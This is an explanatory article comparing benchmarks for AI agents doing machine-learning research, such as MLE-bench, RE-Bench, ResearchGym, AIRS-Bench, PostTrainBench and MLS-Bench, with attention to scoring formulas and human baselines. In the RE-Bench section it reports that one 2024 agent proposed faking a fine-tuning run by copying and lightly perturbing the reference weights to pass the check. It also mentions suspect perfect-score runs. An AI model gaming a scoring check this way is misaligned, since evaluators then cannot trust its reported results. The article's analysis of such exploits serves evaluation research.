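Both model developers and academic groups report Lite scores. The LLM Stats page *MLE-Bench Lite* lists only one model, MiniMax M2.7, at 66.6%. Some groups change the test further. In *DataMaster* (2026), the agent may alter only the data, for example by cleaning it or adding features, while the model and training script stay fixed. Its medal rate therefore measures a narrower skill than other Lite scores do. *EurekAgent* (2026) covers seven of the 22 competitions with one run each and reports medals in six of them, a rate of 85.7% and the highest in its comparison. The two versions of Famou-Agent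 had 71.4% on the same tasks, equivalent to five out of seven, so EurekAgent led them by one competition.

A Lite score is a poor substitute for a score on all 75 competitions. On OpenAI's leaderboard, R&D-Agent with GPT-5, CAIR MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 and Leeroo all score 68.2% on Lite, but 35.1%, 44.0% and 50.7% respectively on the full benchmark. Lite also leaves little room for higher scores, since Disarray won medals in 20 of the 22 competitions.

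In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (a report on a model's tests that is published with its release), OpenAI used a different subset, made up of 30 competitions that it considered especially interesting and diverse. It picked them from tasks under 50 gigabytes and under ten hours. If the ten hours refer to the estimates of engineers' time, this rule excludes the whole high-complexity group. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking on these 30 tasks, but neither score is comparable to those on the public leaderboard.

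### Comparing agents with human medallists

Kaggle requires five gold medals for the title of Grandmaster, its highest rank. In 2024 o1-preview averaged seven per pass through the 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues note this in their paper with several caveats, and in their slides they say comparisons with people are "not apples-to-apples".

MLE-bench gives medals in all 75 competitions, although Kaggle gave none in some of them. The Tabular Playground competitions, for example, are for practice, so an agent's "gold medal" there has no equivalent in a person's official Kaggle record. The new test sets and rewritten grading code could also make agents' scores less comparable with human scores. Chan and colleagues say they kept the new test sets similar to the old ones and expect the scores to be comparable, especially on average. This addresses the concern about a general bias, but a small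 test set can still push an agent over or under the medal threshold in a single competition.

The more serious problem is that agents can use technology the original competitors did not have. Some of the competitions date from 2013, before several kinds of neural network that agents now use routinely existed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their complexity labels reflect how hard a task is for an engineer today. The labels help readers interpret the results, but the medal thresholds are still based on the original competitors' results, so an agent can win a full gold medal in an old competition that modern tools have made easy. The 2024 agents won their medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 and struggled with later ones, as one would expect if newer tools were helping them. But the later competitions are also often harder, so this pattern does not show how much the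 tools helped.

Other differences favour the human competitors. They often had weeks or months and could check their progress on the public leaderboard, while an agent has a day and gets no score. They also had all of the training data, from which MLE-bench usually removes a tenth for its new test set. People choose which competitions to enter, whereas an agent has to attempt all 75, and only nine people have ever won medals in that many. It is unclear whether all these differences together help or hurt the agents, and the balance surely varies between competitions. The medal rate is more trustworthy for comparing agents with each other, as long as they had similar time and hardware, because they face the same test sets and thresholds.

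OpenAI has since stopped measuring agents against human medals in some of its own tests. It has announced a version 2 of the public benchmark, which will correct known faults and keep old and new results separate, but it has postponed the corrections to avoid invalidating the existing leaderboard. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported on MLE-Bench Revised, a benchmark of 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative of the original tasks and replaced those that were too easy or uninformative with problems from 2025 and 2026, including a competition on predicting the behaviour of cells.

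Agents in the revised version can submit up to three times and see their score on the test set, so they can use the test data to improve their solutions. OpenAI now ranks each agent's ordinary solution against a collection of strong solutions, which it produced beforehand with a system that spends extra computation. A score of 50% would mean that the agent did better than half of these machine-made solutions, but would not show how a person would have done. OpenAI describes the revised benchmark as more informative than the original but closer to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to separate good models from better ones.

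## How does RE-Bench compare agents with human experts on seven tasks?

MLE-bench compares agents with people who competed years ago, often over weeks or months, with older tools. RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Bench, gives people and agents the same tasks under the same rules. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recruited machine-learning experts and asked most of them to spend eight hours on one of seven tasks. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues presented the results in *RE-Bench* (2024). Their co-author Neev Parikh explained the design a month later in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*

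### The seven tasks

| Task | What the participant has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a faster version of a function that runs on a graphics processor | Running time |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model | Running time |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one, and how well it would do | Loss |
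| Restricted Architecture | Build a language model without common operations such as division | Loss |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with a scrambled table of word representations | Loss |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old model to answer questions better | Win rate |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and software that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems | Win rate |

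Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. The win-rate tasks measure how often the improved model succeeds, for example by giving an answer that a larger model prefers to a baseline answer.

METR wanted tasks on which a participant could make some progress quickly but would still have room to improve after eight hours. It also wanted problems with no ready answer on the internet, which is why some of the tasks are unusual. For example, a participant who has to build a language model that avoids division can't copy a tutorial. All seven tasks can run on six or fewer graphics processors, and the Rust task needs none.

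Optimize LLM Foundry is closer to everyday engineering. The participant receives a slow script to speed up. The script copies a model, converts its format and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data. The participant can change how the script works, but the script must still train the model. METR checks this by comparing the finished model's weights (its adjustable numbers) with those of a correctly trained reference model. The differences must add up to less than 4.3.

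### From seconds to a score

Seconds, losses and win rates have no common unit, so METR rescales each result. The starting solution scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1. The person who designed the task usually wrote the reference solution, after working on the problem for several days to a week. For a measure where lower is better, the simplest version of the formula is

score = (starting result − participant's result) / (starting result − reference result)

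Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives figures for LLM Foundry. The starting script took 300 seconds and the reference solution took 94. A participant who cut the time to 197 seconds, halfway between the two, would score 0.5. Scores are not capped at 1, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cut the time to 47 seconds, scored (300 − 47)/(300 − 94), or 1.23.

The model card, however, describes this result as double the human baseline score. That matches the ratio of the two running times (94/47 = 2) but not the formula, which gives 1.23. If METR rescaled the logarithm of the time instead, the score would be 1.60. When asked whether the scale is linear, Parikh agreed only that it roughly is. The score for 47 seconds could therefore be 1.23, 1.60 or 2, and the choice affects any average that includes it.

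Averaging scores also gives equal gains the same weight, even though some are harder to achieve than others. METR deliberately left some easy improvements in the starting solutions, so going from 0 to 0.2 usually takes much less skill than going from 0.9 to 1.1.

### The human experts

Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Some were professional contacts of METR, including engineers with experience at leading AI companies, and some were doctoral students from top programmes. Others had applied for engineering jobs at METR and had passed earlier hiring rounds. Experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

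METR gave each expert a task that suited their background, while each agent had to attempt every task. This favours the humans, but Parikh thought the world's best specialists, few of whom METR could hire, would do substantially better still. There were also only about ten attempts per task, so one unusually good or bad attempt can move an agent's rank among the humans on that task by about ten percentile points.

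The experts could search the internet and use language models, so their scores reflect the AI tools available in 2024. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned an AI model and spent eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script, a problem much like LLM Foundry. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. If METR repeated the RE-Bench study with today's tools, the human scores would probably be much higher.

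### The same time, spent differently

METR gives people and agents equal time budgets. It considered equal spending, but chose time because it was simpler and because the split between labour and computing costs is very different for people and agents. On average, an agent's eight-hour run cost $123 in language-model processing, while an expert was paid about $1,855. Neither figure includes the cost of the graphics processors.

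An agent can spend eight hours on one run, or it can make 16 half-hour runs that each start from scratch and keep only the best result. The second method is called best-of-k, where k is the number of runs. If an agent scores 0.5 in a fifth of its half-hour runs and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.1. The chance that all 16 runs fail is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so the best of 16 averages about 0.49. That is almost five times as high, even though the agent is no more skilled.

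The agents of 2024 gained a lot from starting over several times instead of working in one long run, because they tended to get stuck on their first idea. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that 16 fresh starts did much better than one eight-hour run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs and o1-preview with two-hour runs.

METR applied the same method to people. No expert worked on a task for 16 hours. The human score for 16 hours is the better of two experts' eight-hour results, averaged over many random pairs. If six experts scored 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, their average would be 0.5, but the better scores from the 15 possible pairs would average 0.73.

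| Time per task | How METR gets the human score | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Progress two hours into an eight-hour attempt | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | One full attempt | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | Best of four experts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

These results, from Wijk and colleagues, are now out of date, and the two-hour result was always easy to misread. The experts spent most of their first two hours reading and planning, so their scores at that point were close to zero, and the agents' scores were still low at four times as high. The experts also knew they had eight hours, and someone with a two-hour deadline would have started writing code sooner.

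The 32-hour comparison probably understates what people can do, because four separate experts each start from the beginning, while one expert with four working days could build on what they learned on the first day. Agents could also carry lessons from one run to the next, and Parikh called METR's method of discarding everything between runs inefficient. METR had put only limited effort into the scaffolds and expected better ones to raise the agents' scores considerably.

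### Why the score has to be reliable

Keeping the best of 16 runs requires knowing which one is best. In most RE-Bench tasks, people and agents can check their score while they work, so the best run is easy to identify. In the Scaling Law Experiment they can't check it, because the task is to predict the result of a training run they are not allowed to carry out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) therefore uses the average over all runs for that task and the best of 16 for the others.

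Best-of-k selection also picks out any run that gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Because LLM Foundry's test only compared the finished model with the reference model, one agent in 2024 proposed copying the reference model, skipping the training, and changing a few weights slightly at random to simulate it. Parikh called this cheating, and a person who read the code would spot it. A scoring program that didn't detect it would record a near-zero running time and give the run an excellent score. If an agent tried such a trick in 5% of its runs, 56% of 16-run sets would contain at least one such run, and best-of-k would select it.

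The method also assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting damage. METR can delete an agent's work and start again, because each task is mostly self-contained code. An engineer who ruins a training run on thousands of processors has used up money and time, so picking the best of 16 attempts is rarely an option at that scale.

### Scores since 2024

METR continued to use RE-Bench on new models. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the model performed as well as an expert at the 24th percentile when given eight hours on each of six tasks. The agents in the original study had ranked between roughly the 10th and 40th percentiles.

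Later results mostly use a pass mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) counts a RE-Bench run as a success if it reached the average score of the experts who had worked for seven to nine hours, because estimating how long a task agents can handle required a yes-or-no result for each run. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates for 36 models from METR's published run logs, including these ten.

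| Model | Release year | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 2024 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3% |
| o3 | 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 97% |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost always did at least as well as the average expert, so this measure can no longer show how much better a stronger model is. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the older GPT-5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than the model it replaced. The lower scores could be due to real weaknesses on this kind of task, the scaffold, or chance.

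An agent with a low success rate can still produce excellent individual results. In the 2024 study, an agent based on o1-preview wrote a faster kernel than any of the human experts did, although the model passed in only 1% of the logged runs. A METR researcher later combined ideas from several solutions and beat that kernel. Gemini 3 Pro passed in 35% of its runs, but Google DeepMind gives it an average score of 1.04, slightly better than the reference solutions. Much of the difference comes from Google's method, which allows 32 hours per task and, on most tasks, keeps the best of 16 two-hour runs. Google also left out the two win-rate tasks, which need internet access.

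Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Deep Think mode, raised that average to 1.27, still below the level at which Google would start to worry that a model could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind treats a low score on RE-Bench as stronger evidence than a high one, because the tasks cover only a narrow part of what researchers do. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up AI progress much, but one that does well might still be unable to do the rest of a researcher's work.

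METR's recent evaluations give more weight to other tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on work that a program can check, relying mainly on one task, the speedrun, along with information from Anthropic.

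### Leaving out one task

When seven tasks count equally, one task can add up to 14.3 points to a model's lead in average success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 7 points. If it always passed one task that GPT-5 always failed, GPT-5 would lead by 45% to 36% on the other six. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 24 points, and would still lead by at least 11 points with any one task removed. These comparisons hold only if the published averages weight the tasks equally, and they leave out chance variation between runs.

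Normalised scores are more fragile because they have no upper limit. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27 is the average for the same five tasks Google used for Gemini 3 Pro, the five scores add up to 6.35, and the average of the other four depends on how Google scored the 47-second script.

| Score for LLM Foundry | Average of the other four tasks |
|---|---|
| 1.23 (linear in seconds) | 1.28 |
| 1.60 (logarithm of seconds) | 1.19 |
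| 2.00 ("double", as the model card puts it) | 1.09 |

In the last case, about three quarters of the model's lead over the reference solutions comes from one script. The improvement on Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.04 is just as sensitive to a single task, since a gain of 1.15 on any one of the five would produce all of it.

Best-of-k makes the result depend on a few runs as well as a few tasks. Google DeepMind ran each task 24 times, then repeatedly drew 16 of those runs at random and kept the best. If a run can be drawn more than once, as is usual in this method, the single best run is in about half of the draws. An agent that scored 1.5 once and 0.5 in the other 23 runs would get an estimate of about 1.0. Google's 95% confidence intervals reflect this luck within each task, but they don't measure how the model's results would vary with a different set of five tasks.

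### How typical are the tasks?

Parikh named the small sample as a limitation of the study. "Seven tasks is not that many tasks," he said, and METR wanted more to get a better picture of AI research. He was also concerned that most of the seven let an agent try repeatedly and see its score each time. He did not know how much real research works like that.

To measure how far METR's tasks are from real work, Kwa and colleagues checked them for 16 features that make work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks in RE-Bench and a larger METR suite of software problems had 3.2 of these features on average, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, so RE-Bench scores probably overstate agents' research ability.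 But success rates rose about as fast from older to newer models on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones.

RE-Bench tests whether agents can improve weak starting solutions, which is easier than improving code that specialists have refined for years. The starting solutions contain easy gains by design, and the human experts stopped after eight hours. An agent that beats these experts has shown that it can find such gains faster than a skilled newcomer to the problem. METR (2026) considers it plausible that agents can find good solutions to textbook or toy problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods at the frontier.

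## What do the benchmarks that ask for new research methods test?

An agent can do well on MLE-bench by choosing a suitable known model and tuning it for one dataset. A research method has to be useful beyond the dataset it was developed on. Dropout, for example, helps with many kinds of networks and data. In several newer suites, agents have to improve methods of this kind, often starting from code that specialists have already refined.

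Five suites illustrate the main approaches. MLRC-Bench takes its tasks from competitions at research conferences. ResearchGym (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) removes the new method from five recent papers and asks agents to find one as good. AIRS-Bench (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents no starting code and compares their results with the best published ones. PostTrainBench (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has agents train small language models to do well on particular tests. MLS-Bench (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a change to one part of an algorithm helps in several settings.

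| Suite | Year | Tasks | Runs per task | Limit per run | Scoring | Main result at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLRC-Bench | 2025 | 7 | 8, best one counts | 5 hours (10 for one task) | Starting code = 0, top human entry = 100 | 9.3 |
| ResearchGym | 2026 | 5, with 39 sub-tasks | 3 | 12 hours | Agent's result divided by the paper's | 0.39; 1 run in 15 beat the supplied methods |
| AIRS-Bench | 2026 | 20 | 10 or more | 24 hours | Worst agent result = 0, best published result = 1 | 0.40 |
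| PostTrainBench | 2026 | 28 (7 tests, 4 models) | 3 for leading agents, 1 for others | 10 hours | Weighted average of test scores | 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' own versions |
| MLS-Bench | 2026 | 140 | Up to 3 tests before submitting | 20 actions | Worst known method = 0, best = 50 | 36.0, against 42.6 for the best human methods |

Most other suites of this kind are small too. MLGym, from 2025, has 13 tasks in supervised learning, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and algorithmic reasoning. It also supplies software for running agents, which Lupidi and colleagues used in their tests. FML-bench has 8 tasks on fundamental machine-learning problems. The tasks use real research codebases, partly because MLE-bench's emphasis on data pipelines and submission formats may distract from the machine learning. 1GC-7RC has 7 tasks, and FrontierML, from November 2026,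 has 25 challenges.

### Research competitions

The seven MLRC-Bench tasks come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. One task is to predict rainfall from satellite data. Another, called machine unlearning, is to remove the influence of certain examples from a trained model while keeping the rest of what it learned. MLRC-Bench excludes problems that a standard algorithm or a brute-force search over settings could solve.

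The agent receives a working baseline and may change only the files that contain the method. It tries its ideas on a development set, and the benchmark then takes the version that scored best and runs it on a hidden test set. The published figure is the best of eight runs, so it partly reflects luck. The score puts the baseline at 0 and the top human entry at 100, following the simplest version of RE-Bench's formula.

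An agent that scored 100 on every task would have matched the winning entries on problems that standard methods did not solve. At publication, the best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model from December 2024, averaged 9.3. The results by task from *MLRC-Bench* show that little of this performance generalized across tasks.

| Task | Gemini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
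| Rainfall prediction | 43.1 | 47.5 | 14.6 |
| Finding a language model's hidden trigger | 12.9 | 10.4 | 39.9 |
| Machine unlearning | 5.6 | −18.0 | −94.7 |
| Merging language models | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Product recommendation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Locating actions in video | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Learning from few examples | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| **Average** | **9.3** | **5.4** | **−5.2** |
| Average without rainfall | 3.7 | −1.6 | −8.5 |
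| Average without unlearning | 9.9 | 9.3 | 9.7 |

Two thirds of Gemini's total comes from rainfall, the one task on which agents had 10 hours instead of 5. The unlearning task affects the ranking even more. Claude came last of the five models tested, although it had the best or joint best score on four of the seven tasks. Its solution to the unlearning task treated forgetting and remembering as separate goals and did far worse than the starting code. Without that task, the three models in the table score almost the same. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the 9.3 is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

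### Papers with the new method removed

Garikaparthi and colleagues screened 1,387 papers from four major 2025 conferences with the help of a language model, examined 90 by hand and chose five. They deleted each paper's new method from its code but kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper had compared it with. As a check, they put the missing method back and got close to the published scores. Agents may search the web, but only for material dated before October 2024, and 160 pages related to the papers are blocked.

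Most of the 39 sub-tasks apply the same method to other datasets or settings. One paper, on splitting materials-science text into units for a language model, accounts for 12 of them. The sub-tasks help check whether a method generalises, but they are not 39 independent research problems, because an agent that never gets its method to work fails all of a paper's sub-tasks.

The main score, the agent's result divided by the paper's, can be close to 1 even when the agent does clearly worse than the code it was given. In the continual-learning task, a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The strongest older method, whose code the agent already had, gets 86.75% accuracy, and the paper's new method gets 88.01%. An agent based on GPT-5 got 80.42% in its best run, which scores 0.94 when a second accuracy measure is included. On MLRC-Bench's scale, where the supplied method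 is 0 and the human solution is 100, an accuracy of 80.42% would score about −500.

An agent that submitted the strongest older method unchanged on all five tasks would average about 0.95, so a score of 0.9 would show no research progress. GPT-5 averaged 0.39, or 0.76 if only its best run on each task counts. A score well above 1 on all five tasks would mean the agent had found better methods than those in some of the most highly rated papers of 2025.

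GPT-5 beat the supplied methods in one of 15 runs, by 11.5%, and in that run it also beat the paper's own method. That run's task was to identify which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction, and the task's metric has two versions.

| Version of the metric | Best older method | Paper's method | GPT-5's best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPD (A) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| CPD (Z) | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 |

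The 11.5% is an average over two versions. The agent was 31% better than the best older method on one version and 8% worse on the other. So the benchmark's best-known result, an agent beating the human researchers, depends on a single metric from one run of one task.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested newer agents with twice the time and budget. GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.62. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code averaged 0.24 and made no valid submission on three of the five main sub-tasks. Both averages were well below the 0.95 an agent could get by submitting the old methods.

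### Published results without starting code

A task in AIRS-Bench consists of a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one task, the agent has to solve maths word problems from the SVAMP dataset and is scored by accuracy. The agent has 24 hours on one graphics processor and must write all the code itself. It may use pretrained models from the internet, but it is not told the best published score or the method that achieved it. Lupidi and colleagues built about 100 such tasks and kept 20, which come from 17 papers.

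They score the agent by how much of the remaining error it removes:

score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(best published) − φ(worst)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − perfect score|

If the worst agent has 50% accuracy and the best published method has 95%, the agent scores 0 and the method scores 1. The method's error is ten times smaller, 0.05 instead of 0.5. An agent with 90% accuracy has an error five times smaller than the worst agent's, so it scores log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. A linear scale would give it 0.89. An agent with 99.5% accuracy would score 2. Failed runs score 0.

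This treats progress near the top of the scale more sensibly than a linear score, but it has two side effects. The zero point is the worst result by any agent in the study, so adding a worse agent raises the score of every agent still below the published record. And a perfect result has no error left, which makes its score infinite. This happened in *AIRA_2* (2026), a later study of research agents, when a run got every answer right on a task about what pronouns refer to. The paper notes that such results usually come from unfair solutions, so one suspicious run with an infinite score can make the average for the whole benchmark meaningless.

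Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents, based on older or smaller models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The best averaged 0.40. Searching over many versions of a program raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.16, with a single attempt at a solution, to 0.40. A little over half of all submissions were valid. On four of the 20 tasks, at least one agent beat the published record.

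Newer agents do much better on some tasks. In a code-generation task with a published record of 0.187, the agent in *AIRA_2* averaged 0.231 and beat the record in all three runs, while an earlier agent with GPT-5 averaged 0.002. This difference alone adds 0.06 to the average over 20 tasks. On a second pronoun task, the newer agent's advantage was mainly that it succeeded every time. It averaged 0.909 against the earlier agent's 0.694, although the earlier agent's best run was slightly better (0.915 against 0.913).

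A high AIRS-Bench score would show that an agent can start from an empty folder and match results in the research literature, but not that it invented anything, because a good combination of known techniques and a pretrained model earns the same score as a new method. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study research agents, averages the score over all tasks and runs, so there too, successes on a few tasks can hide failures on others.

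### Training small language models

Developers first train a language model to continue text. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but often fails to follow instructions. Post-training, which includes further training on examples of good answers and on feedback, turns it into a useful assistant. In PostTrainBench, an agent post-trains one of four small base models for one target test. The agent has ten hours on a single graphics processor, with internet access and no starting code. The seven tests cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, science, programming, medical advice, creative writing and function calling, which means writing correct commands for other software.

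Rank and colleagues show part of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent first used about 203,000 examples, but training timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished the training and fixed a missing configuration file. After a final round of training on 30,000 examples, accuracy was 37.3%, up from 0% at the start.

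The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is proportional to 1 / (official model's score − base model's score), where the official model is the developer's released post-trained version. Moving from the base model's score to the official model's score on any test therefore adds the same amount to the overall score, about 6.2 points. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official models.

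Part of this gain is less impressive than it seems. The base models get only 8.5% on the science test, GPQA, because they often answer in the wrong format. The models that Opus 4.6 trained get 25.5%, about what random guessing would give, and this rise accounts for a quarter of its overall gain. When Rank and colleagues put worked examples in the base models' prompts instead of training them, the models scored 18.1%.

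| Test | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official models | Contribution to Opus's lead over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% | +5.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% | +0.7 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% | +0.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 0.0 |
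| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% | −0.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% | −0.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% | −0.7 |

Opus's 5.1-point lead over prompting comes entirely from function calling. On the other six tests together, ten hours of training did slightly worse than a few examples in the prompt. Agents also beat the developers most clearly on function calling, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google built a general assistant, while the agent had to prepare the model for only one test. An average of 51% would mean that agents can match each official model one skill at a time, which is easier than building a single model with all seven skills.

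The agents in PostTrainBench could use any method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and spent their effort on the data and settings. Only agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning, as a second stage. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well agents apply a standard method, although an agent could also score well with a new one.

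Scores rose quickly with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% in early 2026. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had compared agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and systems built specifically for post-training, on the same 28 combinations.

### One component in several settings

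MLS-Bench comes closest to testing for a general method. Each of its 140 tasks concerns one part of a machine-learning system, such as the rule for updating a language model's weights, the way a robot learns from demonstrations, or the compression of a finished model. The agent sees the full code of at least three strong human methods and may edit only the part in question. It can't train for longer than those methods did or submit a much larger model. The benchmark then tests the new method in at least three settings, for example on different datasets or model sizes.

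For a measure with no upper limit, Lyu and colleagues use a formula equivalent to

score = 100 × (2 / (1 + 3⁻ʳ) − 1)

where r is the agent's lead over the worst human method, divided by the best human method's lead over it. Matching the best method gives r = 1 and a score of 50. Doubling its lead gives 80 and tripling it gives 93, so one spectacular result can't dominate the average as it can in AIRS-Bench. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings (for three settings, the cube root of their product). A method that scores 80, 80 and 5 gets 32, although the ordinary average is 55. An agent can't make up for failing in one setting by excelling in the others.

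Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, against 42.6 for the best human method on each task. The human figure is below 50 because often no single method is best on every measure and in every setting. Opus did better than the human methods in two of the 12 domains, robotics and optimisation. An agent that scored well above the human figure would have found improvements that hold up under controlled conditions, which is good evidence of research ability. Such a score would not show whether the improvements also work at the scale of the largest models.

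With 140 tasks, no single task has much effect on an agent's average. Leaving out all 13 optimisation tasks, Opus's best domain, would lower its average by only 1.3 points. Small differences between agents still depend on which tasks are included. Without the 12 robotics tasks, Opus and Gemini would both average about 35. Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 rank in the same order on PostTrainBench, although the gaps there are about as large as the variation between runs.

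Testing in several settings can reveal a drop in performance that a benchmark with fewer settings would miss. Lyu and colleagues tried two ways of using more computation on a task, an evolutionary search over programs and further training of the model on its own results. They showed the agent two of the three settings and hid the third. Scores held steady or improved in the visible settings but fell in the hidden one.

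Later studies often use a smaller version, MLS-Bench-Lite, which has 30 tasks instead of 140 and needs about 99 hours of GPU time instead of 705. *JANUS* (2026) uses all 30, while *MLExpert* uses 12, one from each domain. The model trained for *MLExpert* scored 0.43 on a reinforcement-learning task, where its predecessor scored 0.14, but only 0.52 on predicting the effects of mutations, where its predecessor scored 0.51. The three largest gains were in causal discovery, restoring masked text and balancing several goals at once. If each of these was at least as large as the reinforcement-learning gain, four of the 12 tasks together raised the average by at least 0.09, so a study that runs only 12 tasks loses the advantage of the full benchmark's 140.

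### Do agents lack ideas or the skill to carry them out?

If an agent lacks only good ideas, it should do well when given them. When *MLRC-Bench* gave GPT-4o ideas from research papers and top competitors' reports, the model's average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5. *MLRC-Bench* concludes that agents struggle to implement good ideas as well as to find them. But the fall comes entirely from the rainfall task, where the score dropped from 47.5 to 12.3. On the other six tasks, the human ideas raised the average from −1.6 to 2.1, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether agents can implement good ideas.

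Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 the central idea of each deleted method as a hint. In the materials-science task, the score rose from 0.49 in the best run without a hint to 0.83, but no run with a hint beat the older methods. In a reinforcement-learning task, the idea was to train a second model to generate extra experience for the first. The agent described the plan correctly, but its generator never produced any data, and the run scored 0.02. Garikaparthi and colleagues think carrying out an idea is a bigger obstacle than coming up with one, although they tried few runs with hints.

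The later paper *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) concludes instead that execution is no longer the main constraint. It examines 1,338 runs on four base models and seven tests, the same design as PostTrainBench. On average, agents trained a model 3.8 times per run and evaluated it almost 14 times. They completed the whole process and improved on the base model on every test. The results could differ from ResearchGym's because the agents are newer, or because fine-tuning a language model is a routine job with many public examples, while the ResearchGym methods were new in 2025.

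Findings about what agents propose are more consistent across the suites. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on the continual-learning task and found the same two ingredients in each, under different names. Experts who reviewed submissions to MLS-Bench saw mostly recombinations of the supplied methods, and the few new components usually came without a reason why they should help. When Lyu and colleagues asked models to tune a known method instead of inventing one, weaker models' scores rose, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little.

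Lyu and colleagues also tested separately how well agents choose which experiments to run, using five tasks about training language models. Agents normally get three full-size test runs. Here they could use the computation for two of those runs as they liked, for example on many quick trials with smaller models, as human researchers do. GPT-5.4 did better than with the usual three runs, although it used little of the computation available. The other four models did worse, including Claude Opus 4.6, which used a lot.

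## How uncertain is a score that rests on few tasks?

An agent's average score over a handful of tasks estimates both how well it does on those particular tasks and how well it would do on the wider class of problems they represent. The uncertainty of these two estimates can differ by a factor of ten.

### Exactly these tasks, or tasks like them

Suppose an agent always wins a medal in 58 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions and never in the other 17. It scores 77.3% on every run, so its score on the suite is certain. Its chance of winning a medal in a 76th competition is still uncertain, because the estimate rests on only 75 examples, and repeating them doesn't make the estimate more precise.

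In *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its guidance on AI evaluation, the US standards agency NIST defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

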